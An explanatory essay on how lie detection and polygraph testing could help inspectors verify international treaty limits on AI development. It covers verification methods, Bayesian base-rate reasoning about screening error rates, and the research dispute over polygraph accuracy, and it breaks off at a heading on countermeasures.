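# Lie Detection and the Verification of Limits on AI Development

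## What inspectors of an AI agreement would need to find out

Lie detection is the attempt to tell, from a person's body, brain, speech or answers, whether that person is lying or concealing knowledge. Verification, in arms control, means checking that the parties to an agreement keep to it. During the Cold War some researchers proposed combining the two, and the idea is relevant again now that others want states to agree to limit AI development. If such an agreement comes into force, each side will want to know whether the other is cheating, and part of the evidence will be the knowledge of the engineers, managers and officials who do the work.

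Governments would want verification because they do not trust each other. A government might accept that very capable AI could help terrorists build weapons, or could escape human control, and still refuse to restrain its own developers because it fears that a rival would continue in secret. Restraint by one side alone could weaken that side without making anyone much safer.

To train a large AI model, developers run thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, adjusting billions of numbers inside the model until it performs well. This requires buildings, electricity, scarce hardware and staff. An inspecting state (or an international body acting for several states) can therefore look for violations in two ways. Compute-based verification examines the chips, data centres, power use and records of computation. Personnel-based verification draws on what people know, through interviews,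 tests, whistleblowing or intelligence work. An insider is anyone who knows of a violation, whether or not they take part in it.

### Kinds of development limit

A development limit is an agreed rule that restricts how developers build AI. The most detailed example is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation whose staff think that AI far smarter than humans would probably cause human extinction. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote it out article by article in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, with the United States and China as the leading members. They concede that the political will for it does not exist, but it is still a useful example because it includes specific numbers.

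The simplest limit is a cap on training computation, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are elementary pieces of arithmetic. Scher and colleagues would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model, and would cap further training of existing models at 10^23 FLOP. They would prefer to cap a model's abilities, but nobody can reliably predict those before training, whereas anyone with the right records can count operations.

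To make the cap enforceable, a companion rule would require any group of chips more powerful than sixteen H100s (a widely used Nvidia AI chip; sixteen cost about $500,000 in 2025) to be in a declared, monitored facility. Sixteen H100s take about a week to perform 10^22 operations. A run at the cap is a hundred times larger, so it would take about two years on the largest cluster that could legally go undeclared.

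Another kind of limit is a duty to declare large training runs, which in the draft applies from 10^22 FLOP upwards. Before starting a run, the state would hand over the training code, the data and an estimate of the computation, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site would have to approve the run in writing. This duty makes the inspectors' job easier in one respect, because they only have to show that an undeclared run took place, not that it was dangerous.

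States could also require tests before deployment. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research institute RAND by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), gives the example of a rule that developers must measure how far a new model would help someone obtain weapons of mass destruction. If the risk looked unmanageable, the developer would have to reduce it, and show by further tests that it had done so, before releasing the model at scale. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that a model can score below a test's threshold and still be dangerous. Writing a rule that captures the real concern is a separate, unsolved problem.

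The most contentious limit is on research itself. Scher and colleagues would restrict four sorts of work:

- better methods for training general-purpose AI, where these would greatly raise its abilities or cut the computation it needs
- ways of spreading training over many sites so that it escapes monitoring
- advances in manufacturing AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

An international technical body would sort this research into "controlled" work, which states must monitor and open to review, and "prohibited" work, which they must stop. States could not fund, teach or publish the prohibited kind. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or medical diagnosis, would remain unrestricted.

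They call the restriction unfortunate but argue that the cap is useless without it. By their figures, better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, in a little over four years a developer could do with 10^22 FLOP what takes 10^24 today. The cap would then permit models as capable as those that need a hundred times the capped amount of computation today. Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed sevenfold by itself.

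The argument seems sound as far as it goes, but it leaves inspectors with a much harder job. A training run at the cap needs a lot of hardware, while a new algorithm may need only a few people and a whiteboard. Scher and colleagues accept that a small group working on a different approach to AI might use only commonly available computers. They mostly propose monitoring people, by interviewing researchers who used to work on restricted topics or now work close to them, tracking where those researchers are employed, and placing auditors inside high-risk organisations. They estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, which is few enough to keep track of. Millions or tens of millions of people have basic technical knowledge of AI, which is too many to track.

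### The four questions

Baker and colleagues give the clearest account of what an inspecting state must establish. They consider only large-scale activity, meaning thousands of high-end AI chips running for several months, and assume that the inspected state first declares its large chip clusters and what it uses them for. Inspectors must then find out whether the declared activity follows the rules and whether there is any undeclared activity. Each of these questions divides into two, making four in all.

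*Were the declared models made as claimed?* A state might submit the records of a permitted training run in place of the real one. Inspectors could re-run randomly chosen stretches of the declared training on chips they trust and check whether the results roughly match. A determined cheat may be able to forge records that pass this check, and researchers are still developing defences against such forgeries. An engineer who worked on the real run would already know that the records were false.

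*Do the declared models have the required properties?* An honestly declared model may still violate the agreement, for instance because its training data include forbidden biological sequences. Technical inspection has its clearest advantage over questioning people on this question. Inspectors with access to the model and the data can test them, and a developer's sincere opinion that the model is safe adds little. An insider could, however, reveal whether colleagues had obtained the test questions in advance and trained the model to pass.

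*Is all use of the known data centres accounted for?* A data centre might run its declared jobs by day and a forbidden one at night. Power meters and other sensors could show that the chips were doing more work than the declared jobs require. But these measurements have a margin of error, and a small secret project could fall within it. The technician who scheduled the extra job would know about it regardless of its size, but getting the technician to speak would be difficult.

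Inspectors would need to find out whether there are hidden data centres or stocks of chips, because they can attach power meters only to buildings they know about. They could track chips from the factory onwards to see if any go missing, and search satellite images, including infrared ones, for large unexplained sites. Data centres that are underground or disguised as something else will be hard to spot by satellite. But the workers who dig the hole, lay the cables and deliver the servers may know enough to raise the alarm, even if they know nothing about AI.

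Inspectors need to be able to answer all four questions well, because a state that wants to cheat can choose the violation they are least likely to detect. Suppose they would catch a forged training record nine times in ten but a hidden data centre only three times in ten. A state would then do better to build the hidden data centre, and inspectors would catch it only three times in ten, however good their other checks were. (Baker and colleagues note an exception, in which a state spreads a violation over several categories so that no part of it looks large.) Testimony is therefore most useful where the physical evidence is weakest, which seems to mean for finding hidden sites more than for checking the properties of a declared model.

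None of the four questions quite covers the draft treaty's research restrictions. Baker and colleagues ask about large-scale computing, but a banned line of research may use very little of it. Inspectors would also need to find out whether anyone is working on a forbidden idea, and for small projects they may have hardly anything to examine except the researchers.

### Six layers of verification

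Baker and colleagues sort the available methods into six "layers", each of which, if states built it fully, could in principle answer all four questions. Three are technical:

1. Security features inside the AI chips themselves, which could keep trustworthy records of what each chip has done.
2. Network taps, which are devices that sample the data passing between chips, so that inspectors can compare the traffic with the declared work.
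3. Analog sensors, such as power meters, combined with re-running parts of the declared work on trusted chips.

The other three depend on people:

4. Whistleblower programmes, which give staff a safe and confidential way to report a violation, and perhaps a reward for doing so.
5. Interviews of personnel, in which someone may give a violation away without meaning to, through inconsistencies or a lie that fails to convince.
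6. National intelligence activities, including human sources, intercepted communications and hacking. These need no cooperation from the inspected state.

The technical layers are not ready. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around them until engineers make substantial progress on a long list of problems, and some versions would require redesigning hardware or installing millions of devices. The people-based layers need little new technology, and governments have used all of them before, so Baker and colleagues regard them as the ones states could use on short notice. Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, in a 2024 report on verification, also count interviews and whistleblowing among the methods usable soon, and the draft treaty relies on both.

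Baker and colleagues are confident that the people-based layers are available, but describe their reliability as "unclear". Whistleblowing depends on how many people a violation needs and how loyal they are, and interviews depend on how well those people lie. Better lie-detection technology could make interviews more robust, they say, but they decline to recommend developing it because governments could easily abuse it. They give no estimate of how often an interview would expose a real violation, and this is the most important unknown. An optimist can argue that hundreds of people work on a typical frontier model, and that so large a group could hardly keep a secret. A sceptic can answer that a state bent on cheating would instead pick a few trusted people and watch them closely.

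The six layers may also provide less safety than their number suggests. Baker and colleagues call them "largely independent", which is plausible between the technical layers and the people-based ones, since fooling a power meter and silencing an engineer are different tasks. It is less plausible among the three people-based layers, because a project can weaken whistleblowing, interviews and recruitment by foreign intelligence services all at once by keeping its team small, well vetted and closely watched. Handing more of the research to AI systems would also weaken them, since the project would have fewer human insiders.

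Personnel-based verification can support technical verification. A state trying to defeat a chip's security features would need people to find a flaw, tamper with the hardware or alter the design at the factory, and any of them might reveal the effort.

### Where diplomacy stands

Governments have begun to discuss limits on AI but are a long way from discussing inspectors. The United States and China, whose participation any serious agreement would need, held a first dialogue on AI in September 2026, according to Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026). At a summit in Washington that month, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, which reported "no major breakthroughs" in the meeting as a whole. They also planned a "Super Intelligence Dialogue"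 to meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). An incident channel could be valuable in a crisis, but it is a weak check on compliance because it carries only what each government chooses to send.

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed to establish what *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (BigGo Finance, 2026) calls "minimum guardrails" for AI. The report does not list them. The one specific commitment came from the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, who said the next day that both leaders wanted humans always involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This is a limit on using AI, not on developing it, and *Trump and Xi agreed to keep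 humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side had explained how it would work. The two countries still disagree over AI chips and export controls (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026), which is a problem for compute-based verification because much of it consists of knowing where the chips are.

On 30 November Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for a broader agreement, a "Manchester Compact" on AI, to be reached during Britain's presidency of the G20 group of major economies in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four guardrails: that AI does what people want and people can step in when it goes wrong; that developers disclose risks and report incidents quickly; that independent experts can check how developers manage those risks; and that AI serves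 the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors. The government's AI Security Institute is to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that the institute has warned of "significant limitations" in present safety methods.

The expert checks are the closest thing here to verification, but they concern whether companies manage their risks. The British announcement contains no cap on computation, no right for one state to inspect another and no procedure for a suspected violation. The public accounts of the American and Chinese talks don't describe any such terms either.

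The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues gives an idea of what verification terms would look like. Credible information about a secret project, whether from a whistleblower or a state's own intelligence work, can lead to a challenge inspection. This is a physical inspection of the suspected site at short notice, with access due within 24 hours. But it needs the consensus of an executive council whose first members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection on its territory.

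## How a test's error rates turn into verdicts about people

Suppose inspectors question the staff of an AI laboratory with a lie detector, and one engineer fails. Whether that result is credible enough to justify a challenge inspection depends on how often the test makes mistakes and, to a surprising degree, on how many of the staff are hiding something.

### Two kinds of mistake

A lie-detection test can miss a liar or flag someone who is telling the truth, so we need two numbers to describe how well it works. Sensitivity is the share of liars the test flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of truthful people it flags. A test with 80% sensitivity and a 25% false-alarm rate catches eight liars in ten and wrongly flags one truthful person in four.

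Both definitions assume that everyone agrees on what counts as deception, but that agreement can be hard to reach. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a scientific committee's review for the US government, gives an example from the Department of Energy. The department used the polygraph, which records breathing, heart rate, blood pressure and sweating during questioning, to look for spies and saboteurs among its staff. Of the first 2,000 people it tested, 85 reacted strongly enough to need more testing, and the department cleared them after they admitted minor security lapses. Some of the programme's representatives counted these results as successes, but if the aim was to find spies, they were false alarms, unless someone was hiding something worse.

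Inspectors of an AI agreement could face the same problem. An engineer asked about undeclared training runs may react because of a small experiment that nobody logged. The inspectors would have to decide beforehand whether such an experiment counts as a violation, and tell the engineer.

### Thresholds and the accuracy index

Most tests produce a score, and somebody has to choose the threshold above which the test flags someone. For a given test, lowering the threshold catches more liars but also flags more truthful people, because weaker evidence is enough for a flag. Raising it has the opposite effects.

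The National Research Council stresses that the threshold is a policy choice, and found little awareness of this among the agencies that use polygraphs. Examiners also differ in how much evidence they need before judging someone guilty. The Council describes an experiment by Szucko and Kleinmuntz, published in 1981, in which six experienced interpreters read the polygraph charts of 15 people guilty of a mock crime and 15 innocent people. They rated their confidence in each person's guilt on an eight-category scale. With the same cutoff on that scale for all six, the most cautious interpreter would have wrongly flagged 27% of the innocent people and the least cautious 76%. Under an AI agreement, governments would presumably argue about the threshold too, since the inspecting state would worry more about missed violations and the inspected state more about false accusations.

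To compare tests fairly, researchers need a measure that does not depend on the threshold. They can plot each test's sensitivity against its false-alarm rate at every possible threshold. The area under the resulting curve is the accuracy index, which is 0.5 for a test that does no better than chance and 1.0 for a perfect one.

The index is also the chance that a randomly chosen deceptive person scores higher than a randomly chosen truthful person. This is different from the share of people the test judges correctly. By the National Research Council's figures, a test with an index of 0.80 judges 72.5% of people correctly when the threshold makes both kinds of mistake equally likely.

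Advocates of a test often quote the percentage of correct verdicts instead, which can mislead because an examiner can look very accurate by declaring every hard case inconclusive. Yankee and Grimsley (2000), in *Test and Retest Accuracy of a Psychophysiological Detection of Deception Test*, gave 72 people the same polygraph test twice, with half of them assigned to be guilty of a mock crime. The first test was right about 67% of them, or 94% excluding inconclusive results, so nearly three in ten results were inconclusive.

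### Bayes' rule

When someone fails the test, an inspector wants to know the chance that this person is deceptive. Sensitivity is the reverse, the chance that a deceptive person fails. To get from sensitivity to the chance of deception, the inspector needs the base rate, the share of people tested who are deceptive.

Call the base rate *b*, the sensitivity *s* and the false-alarm rate *f*. Out of everyone tested, a share *b* are deceptive, and the test flags a share *s* of those, so deceptive people whom the test flags make up *b* × *s* of the total. The truthful people are a share 1 − *b*, and those whom the test flags make up (1 − *b*) × *f*. Dividing the deceptive flags by all the flags gives Bayes' rule for this case:

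chance that a flagged person is deceptive = (*b* × *s*) / (*b* × *s* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

The rule is simpler in terms of odds. A flag multiplies the odds that someone is deceptive by *s*/*f*, the test's sensitivity divided by its false-alarm rate, whatever the odds were before. With a sensitivity of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 25%, a flag makes the odds 3.2 times as high, so odds of 1 to 1 become about 3 to 1 in favour of deception, and odds of 1 to 1,000 become about 1 to 310.

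### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

The National Research Council considered a hypothetical group of 10,000 government employees, including 10 spies. It assumed an accuracy index of 0.90, higher than it thought polygraph tests could achieve in practice. The counts below come from its review, and the last column is calculated from them.

| Threshold | Spies flagged | Innocent people flagged | Spies who pass | Innocent people who pass | Share of flagged people who are spies |
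|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient (catches 80% of spies) | 8 | 1,598 | 2 | 8,392 | 0.5% |
| Middle (catches 50%) | 5 | 340 | 5 | 9,650 | 1.4% |
| Strict (catches 20%) | 2 | 39 | 8 | 9,951 | 4.9% |

At the lenient threshold, investigators would have to find 8 spies among 1,606 suspects. At the strict threshold, they would have only 41 suspects, but 8 of the 10 spies would have passed. The strict threshold classifies 99.5% of the employees correctly, but declaring everyone innocent without any test would be correct for 99.9% of them.

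Failing the same test is much stronger evidence of guilt in a group where more people are guilty. If half of 10,000 criminal suspects are guilty, the lenient threshold flags 4,000 guilty people and 800 innocent ones, so 83% of those who fail are guilty. Success in criminal investigations is therefore poor evidence that a test will work for screening employees. The National Research Council concluded that the polygraph was not accurate enough for federal agencies to rely on in employee screening.

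### Twenty insiders among 1,000 laboratory staff

An AI laboratory with a secret project may be a somewhat easier case than a government department with a few spies, because a large violation needs more people. Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 staff, 20 of whom know of a forbidden training run and deny it. The base rate is then 2%, twenty times that of the spy example. Suppose also that the test has an accuracy index of 0.86, the median in the laboratory polygraph studies that the National Research Council reviewed.

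To turn the index into a false-alarm rate, one has to assume something about how the scores are spread. The usual assumption is that truthful people's scores follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), and that insiders' scores follow another of the same width, centred higher up. The calculation then goes as follows:

1. The index requires a random insider to outscore a random truthful person 86% of the time. This fixes the distance between the centres of the two curves at about 1.53 standard deviations (the standard deviation being the usual measure of a curve's width).
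2. To catch 80% of insiders, the threshold must lie 0.84 standard deviations below the centre of their curve. That is 0.69 above the centre of the truthful curve.
3. About 25% of a normal curve (24.6%, more exactly) lies above that point, and this is the false-alarm rate.

The test therefore flags 16 of the 20 insiders and about 241 of the 980 truthful staff. Of the 257 people who fail, about 6% are insiders. The engineer who failed is probably innocent, with odds of about 15 to 1.

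The National Research Council used the same pair of curves for its calculations. It warned readers not to take the exact results literally, but expected the orders of magnitude to hold. The 6% is probably too optimistic, since tests tend to do worse in the field than in the laboratory.

A stricter threshold makes each flag more informative. If the inspectors accept catching only 20% of insiders, the false-alarm rate falls to about 0.9%, and the test flags 4 insiders and about 9 truthful people. Nearly a third of the people flagged are now insiders, but the other 16 insiders pass.

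Passing the test doesn't prove much either. At the lenient threshold, 4 of the 743 people who pass are insiders, so a pass lowers the chance that someone is an insider from 2% to about 0.5%. At the strict threshold, a pass lowers that chance only to 1.6%. The National Research Council found that security officials widely believed passing a polygraph "clears" a person, and it thought this belief was dangerous because it could lead agencies to relax their other precautions.

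### If insiders are more common

With a base rate of 20%, the same laboratory has 200 insiders and 800 truthful staff. The same test at the lenient threshold flags 160 insiders and about 197 truthful people, so about 45% of those who fail are insiders. Improving the test has a smaller effect. If the base rate stayed at 2% and the accuracy index rose from 0.86 to 0.90, the test would still flag about 160 truthful people along with the 16 insiders, and only 9% of those who failed would be insiders.

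A secret project with 200 insiders out of 1,000 staff seems unlikely, but inspectors could reach the same base rate by testing fewer people. Suppose a tip or a power reading points to one data centre, where 100 people work, including all 20 insiders. If inspectors tested only these 100, they would flag the same 16 insiders but only about 20 innocent people. They would need evidence to choose whom to test. If they chose 100 of the 1,000 staff at random, they would flag fewer innocent people than by testing everyone, but still only 6% of those who failed would be insiders.

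After the group is narrowed, each truthful person in the data centre still has a one-in-four chance of failing. A pass also becomes less reassuring, because about 6% of the people who pass are now insiders.

### If inspectors repeat the test

One way to reduce the number of false alarms is to retest everyone who failed and suspect only those who fail twice. If the two results were independent, the rates would multiply, as the National Research Council explains. Sensitivity would fall to 64% and the false-alarm rate to about 6%. About 13 insiders and 59 innocent people would still be suspects, so 18% of the suspects would be insiders. A third round would raise this share to about 41%, with 10 insiders left.

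Independence here means that a truthful person who failed the first test is no more likely to fail the second than any other truthful person. This is unlikely to hold for a lie detector. Someone who failed because accusations make them anxious, or because they misunderstood a question, will probably be just as anxious or confused the next day. They may be more anxious, since they now know they are under suspicion. Suppose, using figures invented for illustration, that truthful people who fail once have a 60% chance of failing again, and insiders who fail once have a 90% chance. The second test then leaves about 14 insiders and 145 innocent people under suspicion, so only 9% of the suspects are insiders. If everyone got the same result twice, the second test would add nothing.

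Medical screening has the same difficulty. *Bayesian updating and sequential testing* warns that repeating a test under the same conditions may not give an independent result, and recommends following a positive result with a different test where one exists. The second test should also work on a different principle, because similar tests tend to make the same mistakes, as *An Iterative, Frequentist Approach for Latent Class Analysis* points out for diagnostic tests on animals. A second polygraph examination with new questions would probably not be different enough.

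There is little direct evidence on how often a lie detector misjudges the same person twice. In the experiment by Yankee and Grimsley, overall accuracy was 67% on the first test and 61% on the second, so practice did not improve it. Inspectors would need to know whether the second test misjudged the same people as the first, but these figures don't show that.

### If a flag leads only to a further check

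If inspectors accused everyone who failed the test, they would make about 15 false accusations for every correct one, and the inspected state would have good reason to expel them. The National Research Council recommended that agencies insisting on polygraph screening use a failed test only to trigger a detailed investigation, never as grounds for action against an employee.

Doctors do something similar with cancer, using a cheap screening test such as a mammogram to decide which patients need a biopsy. This works because a biopsy is much more accurate than a mammogram. The National Research Council knew of no test that could follow up a polygraph in the same way, which left only slow and expensive investigation.

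For an AI agreement, the further check could be physical. Inspectors might compare an engineer's computing logs, travel and working hours with the work that the laboratory declared. Suppose this check implicates three-quarters of insiders and 1% of innocent people, and that its errors are independent of the lie detector's. Of the 257 people who failed the lie detector test, it would implicate 12 insiders and 2 or 3 innocent people, so more than 80% of the final suspects would be insiders. Most of this improvement would come from the second check. The lie detector would reduce the number of people to investigate from 1,000 to 257, but it would miss 4 insiders.

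Investigating a quarter of a laboratory is still a great deal of work, and the inspected state may not allow it. But inspectors may not need to catch everyone. A spy who passes can go on doing damage, whereas the 20 insiders here all know about the same training run, and one of them may be enough to expose it. In that case the strict threshold looks more attractive, since it gives inspectors about 13 people to investigate, 4 of whom are insiders. (Inspectors might also learn something from the number of flags in a whole workforce without identifying any insider, which is a separate calculation.)

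## The polygraph

Experts still disagree about how well the polygraph works. CREST's *The Polygraph* is a recent debate for security practitioners between the psychologist Aldert Vrij and the psychiatrist Don Grubin. Vrij criticised most polygraph testing, while Grubin, who helped bring it into the supervision of British sex offenders, defended it. Both agreed that accuracy depends much less on the machine than on the questions and the examiner.

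The usual polygraph test, the comparison question test, compares a person's bodily responses to questions about the matter at issue with their responses to other uncomfortable questions.

### A test step by step

Gershon Ben-Shakhar's *A Critical Review of the Control Questions Test (CQT)* describes the version of the polygraph test that police forces typically use. Suppose they suspect someone of breaking into a flat. The examiner reads the case file, talks to the investigator and often learns whether the suspect has a criminal record. The examiner then interviews the suspect, who gives their side of the story. Together they go over the wording of every question so that each can be answered yes or no. The examiner also tries to convince the suspect that the machine is highly accurate, usually with a rigged card demonstration.

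For the test itself, the suspect wears a tube around the chest and abdomen to record breathing, electrodes on two fingers to record sweating, and a partly inflated cuff on the upper arm to record changes in blood pressure. The examiner asks three kinds of question:

- Relevant questions are about the crime, such as whether the suspect broke into the flat last Friday night.
- Comparison questions (older work calls them "control questions") are about vaguer misconduct of a similar sort, such as whether the suspect has ever taken something that belonged to someone else.
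- Irrelevant questions are neutral, such as whether the suspect is sitting on a chair. They absorb the reaction that any opening question produces, and give the suspect a rest.

A series has 10 to 12 questions and takes about five minutes, according to *Development of a Deep-Learning-Based Computerized Scoring Algorithm*. The examiner usually goes through the series three or four times.

The examiner must prepare the comparison questions carefully, because everyone is meant to answer "no" to them while lying or at least feeling unsure. Vrij explained in the CREST debate that examiners do this by giving the impression that anyone who answers "yes" would become the main suspect. In theory, an innocent person then worries most about the comparison questions, while a guilty person worries most about the questions on the crime.

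Many examiners score the charts with a method dating from 1963. They pair each relevant question with a comparison question and, for each sensor, give the pair a number from −3 to +3. The number is positive if the response to the comparison question was stronger, and its size reflects how much the responses differed. With two pairs, three sensors and three rounds, there are 18 numbers, and the total can range from −54 to +54. A total above +5 counts as truthful, a total below −5 counts as deceptive, and anything in between is inconclusive. Someone whose numbers average only a third of a point therefore passes, with a total of +6. Some agencies judge the charts by overall impression instead of using numbers.

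### Why truthful people can fail

No bodily response is specific to lying, and supporters of the polygraph accept this. Ben-Shakhar quotes one of the most prominent, David Raskin, who wrote in 1986 that "no known physiological response or pattern of responses is unique to deception". Fear, surprise and anxiety about the test can all produce the same responses as lying, so the examiner has to infer deception from which questions disturbed the person most.

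This inference works only if truthful people worry more about the comparison questions than about the relevant ones. Ben-Shakhar thinks there is little reason to expect that. An innocent suspect can easily see which question is about the burglary and knows that a wrong verdict on it could lead to prison. In a properly controlled test, the two questions would look the same to an innocent person. By the test's own logic, someone who has hardly ever stolen anything is also more likely to fail than a habitual thief, because they have less reason to worry about the comparison question.

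Grubin argues that the polygraph picks up how much a question matters to someone and how much mental work it demands, rather than lying itself. On this view, a guilty person has more to think about when the crime comes up. Glomb (2026), in *Toward a New Paradigm in Deception Detection*, similarly treats the physiological responses as signs of how people appraise each question, but this account is still a proposal with a research agenda. In 2003, the National Research Council called the theory behind the test "quite weak."

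The lack of a theory of how the polygraph works matters because examiners often never learn who was lying, so they can't easily check whether the test works. Defenders compare the polygraph to aspirin, which doctors used for decades without knowing how it worked, but those doctors could see whether their patients got better. Without a theory, it is also hard to say whether results from psychology students apply to engineers whose government is watching them.

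The National Research Council cites evidence that truthful people may respond like liars on a polygraph test if they belong to a stigmatised group or if others believe them guilty. In one set of 1,141 examinations from training classes, truthful African Americans failed significantly more often than truthful white people, although a later set of 375 showed no reliable difference. Nobody seems to have studied tests in which an examiner from one country questions a rival country's scientists.

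The examiner's expectations may also affect the result. An examiner who suspects someone can dwell on the relevant questions, even unintentionally, and make them more worrying. Direct evidence for this is limited. In one experiment, expectations changed how examiners scored charts that had earlier been inconclusive, but not the clearer ones. Another experiment, with only 28 examinations, found no effect.

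### The 2003 review

The National Research Council used a low standard to select studies for estimating the polygraph's accuracy, and 57 met it. Most of the relevant research fell short of what American science agencies normally require before they fund a project.

Fifty of the studies took place in laboratories. They contained 52 datasets and 3,099 examinations, typically about a mock crime. Most of the people examined were students, military trainees and other volunteers. The median accuracy index was 0.86, and the middle half of the datasets lay between 0.81 and 0.91. These figures include some recognition tests; the median for comparison question tests alone was 0.85.

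The National Research Council was struck by how much results varied between studies. Among studies with a false-alarm rate of about 10%, sensitivity ranged from 43% to 100%. Some of this variation was due to chance, since the typical dataset had only 48 people, but chance did not explain all of it. Neither did the quality of the studies or the source of their funding. If anything, later studies reported lower accuracy than earlier ones.

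The other seven studies covered 582 tests from real criminal cases. Their median index was 0.89, but individual studies ranged from 0.71 to nearly 1.00. The median was statistically indistinguishable from that of the laboratory studies.

The committee concluded that polygraph tests about a known event can tell lies from truth "well above chance, though well below perfection". It also thought the published figures overstated the tests' accuracy in ordinary practice. Medical tests seldom do as well in general use as in their first trials, which use clear-cut cases and expert staff. Polygraph experiments have the same advantages, because the examiners are well trained, the event is recent, and everyone knows exactly what the lie is about.

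The committee found no good evidence that higher stakes improve accuracy, though some practitioners argue that the test works better in real life because guilty people have more to fear. Innocent people also have more to fear. The committee said it could not estimate the size of the exaggeration.

### Screening for unknown offences

An agency that screens its staff has no particular event to ask about, so it asks general questions such as "Have you ever given classified information to an unauthorised person?" The National Research Council gave several reasons to expect the polygraph to be less accurate with such questions. A general question about past conduct resembles a comparison question, so the contrast between the two is weaker. People may also be unsure whether a minor lapse, like those at the Department of Energy, makes their answer a lie.

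Only four studies that simulated screening met the committee's minimum standard. In one experiment by Barland, Honts and Barger, examiners missed 66% of the guilty people. A study of the test that the US Department of Energy used for its staff found a much better accuracy index of 0.90, but its design inflated the result. When a truthful person failed, the examiner looked for an innocent explanation and could then remove that person from the study, but nobody looked for reasons to remove liars who failed. The other two were small pilot studies with poor results.

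The only study of real screening covered 769 applicants for security jobs at Atlanta's airport, and it fell below the committee's standard. It gave an index of 0.81 for a different kind of polygraph test, with questions about matters such as bankruptcies and convictions.

In several of the simulations, examiners could tell to some extent who was lying but not which question the person had lied about. An examiner who follows up the question with the strongest response may therefore be asking about the wrong topic. A liar can then admit to something trivial on that topic, satisfy the examiner and leave.

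Grubin blames the lower accuracy of screening on a lack of data instead. A test about one issue might ask three relevant questions three times each, which gives nine responses on that issue, whereas a test about three issues gives only three responses on each. Grubin therefore prefers to screen for one issue at a time, but believes screening is still about 80% accurate. Vrij replied in the CREST debate that no peer-reviewed research supports this figure, and Grubin did not produce any.

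### The dispute over field accuracy

In *Current status of forensic lie detection with the comparison question technique*, Iacono and Ben-Shakhar (2019) reviewed the research published after the National Research Council's report. They found that the quality of the research had changed little, that the test's error rate was still unknown, and that advocates who claimed an accuracy of 90% or more had misrepresented the report.

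*A comprehensive meta-analysis of the comparison question polygraph test* (Honts, Thurber and Handler, 2021) is much more favourable. Two of its three authors are licensed polygraph examiners who also work as expert witnesses, which they disclose. They pooled 138 datasets, 59 of them too recent for the 2003 review, and left out broad pre-employment screening. Their main measure is the correlation between the truth and the verdict, which is 0 if the two are unrelated and 1 if every verdict is right. Inconclusive verdicts lower it, but by less than errors do. The average was 0.69, which they convert to an accuracy index of 0.91.

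The two sides' laboratory figures are closer than the argument suggests. The average correlation was 0.64 in experiments and 0.76 in field studies, which the same conversion turns into accuracy indices of about 0.88 and 0.95. The experiments therefore roughly agree with the 2003 review, and the main question is whether the field figure can be right.

Honts and colleagues attribute the difference to motivation. The correlation was 0.61 where nothing depended on the result, 0.65 where there was some reward, and 0.76 where the consequences were real. But nearly all the datasets with real consequences came from field studies. Among the experiments alone, a reward made no statistically significant difference. The higher correlation could therefore reflect either the stakes or how field researchers choose their cases.

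To measure accuracy, researchers need to know who was lying, and in field studies they usually learn this from a confession. William Iacono has argued since 1991 that relying on confessions could make even a worthless test look accurate. The following example, with invented numbers, shows how.

Suppose the polygraph is no better than tossing a coin. The police are investigating 1,000 burglaries, each with one guilty and one innocent suspect, and test each pair in random order. If the first suspect fails, the examiner interrogates that person and does not test the other. One in five guilty people confess when interrogated, and innocent people never do.

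1. In 500 cases the guilty suspect goes first, and in 250 of these the guilty suspect fails.
2. In the other 500 the innocent suspect goes first. In 250 of these the innocent suspect passes, so the examiner tests the guilty one, who fails in 125.
3. The examiner thus interrogates 375 guilty suspects, and 75 of them confess.
4. In 25 of these 75 cases an innocent suspect had already passed, and the confession clears that person.

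Researchers who collect the confirmed cases will find 75 guilty people, all of whom failed, and 25 innocent people, all of whom passed, so the coin toss will appear to be perfect. The 375 guilty people who passed and the 375 innocent people who failed are missing from the data because no confession exposed the mistakes. Having a second examiner or a computer score the same charts would not help, since those cases would still be missing.

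Honts and Thurber (2019), in *Analyzing Iacono's Thought Experiment*, reply that Iacono seems to have started from the conclusion and worked backwards. Real investigations are less tidy than the thought experiment, and other evidence sometimes exposes a polygraph error. Honts and colleagues add that no field study has found as many false positives as true positives. This second argument is weak because a badly selected sample would produce the same result.

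Better evidence comes from two field studies that tested people in pairs and used the pairing, not confessions, to work out who was guilty. The correlations were 0.72 and 0.80, no lower than the simple average of 0.71 across field studies. Krapohl, Shull and Ryan (2002), in *Does the Confession Criterion in Case Selection Inflate Polygraph Accuracy Estimates?*, drew on 3,349 US Army examinations to compare guilty suspects who had confessed with guilty suspects whom investigators had caught in other ways. They found no significant differences in how detectable the two groups were. This suggests that people who confess do not have unusually clear charts, but the study could not include guilty people who passed and were never caught.

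Selecting cases by confession probably inflates the field figures, but nobody knows by how much. Honts and colleagues themselves call it disturbing that the field studies all use the same method. A test that works in the laboratory is unlikely to be worthless outside it, but an inspector should probably plan for an index somewhat below 0.86 rather than 0.95.

### Countermeasures

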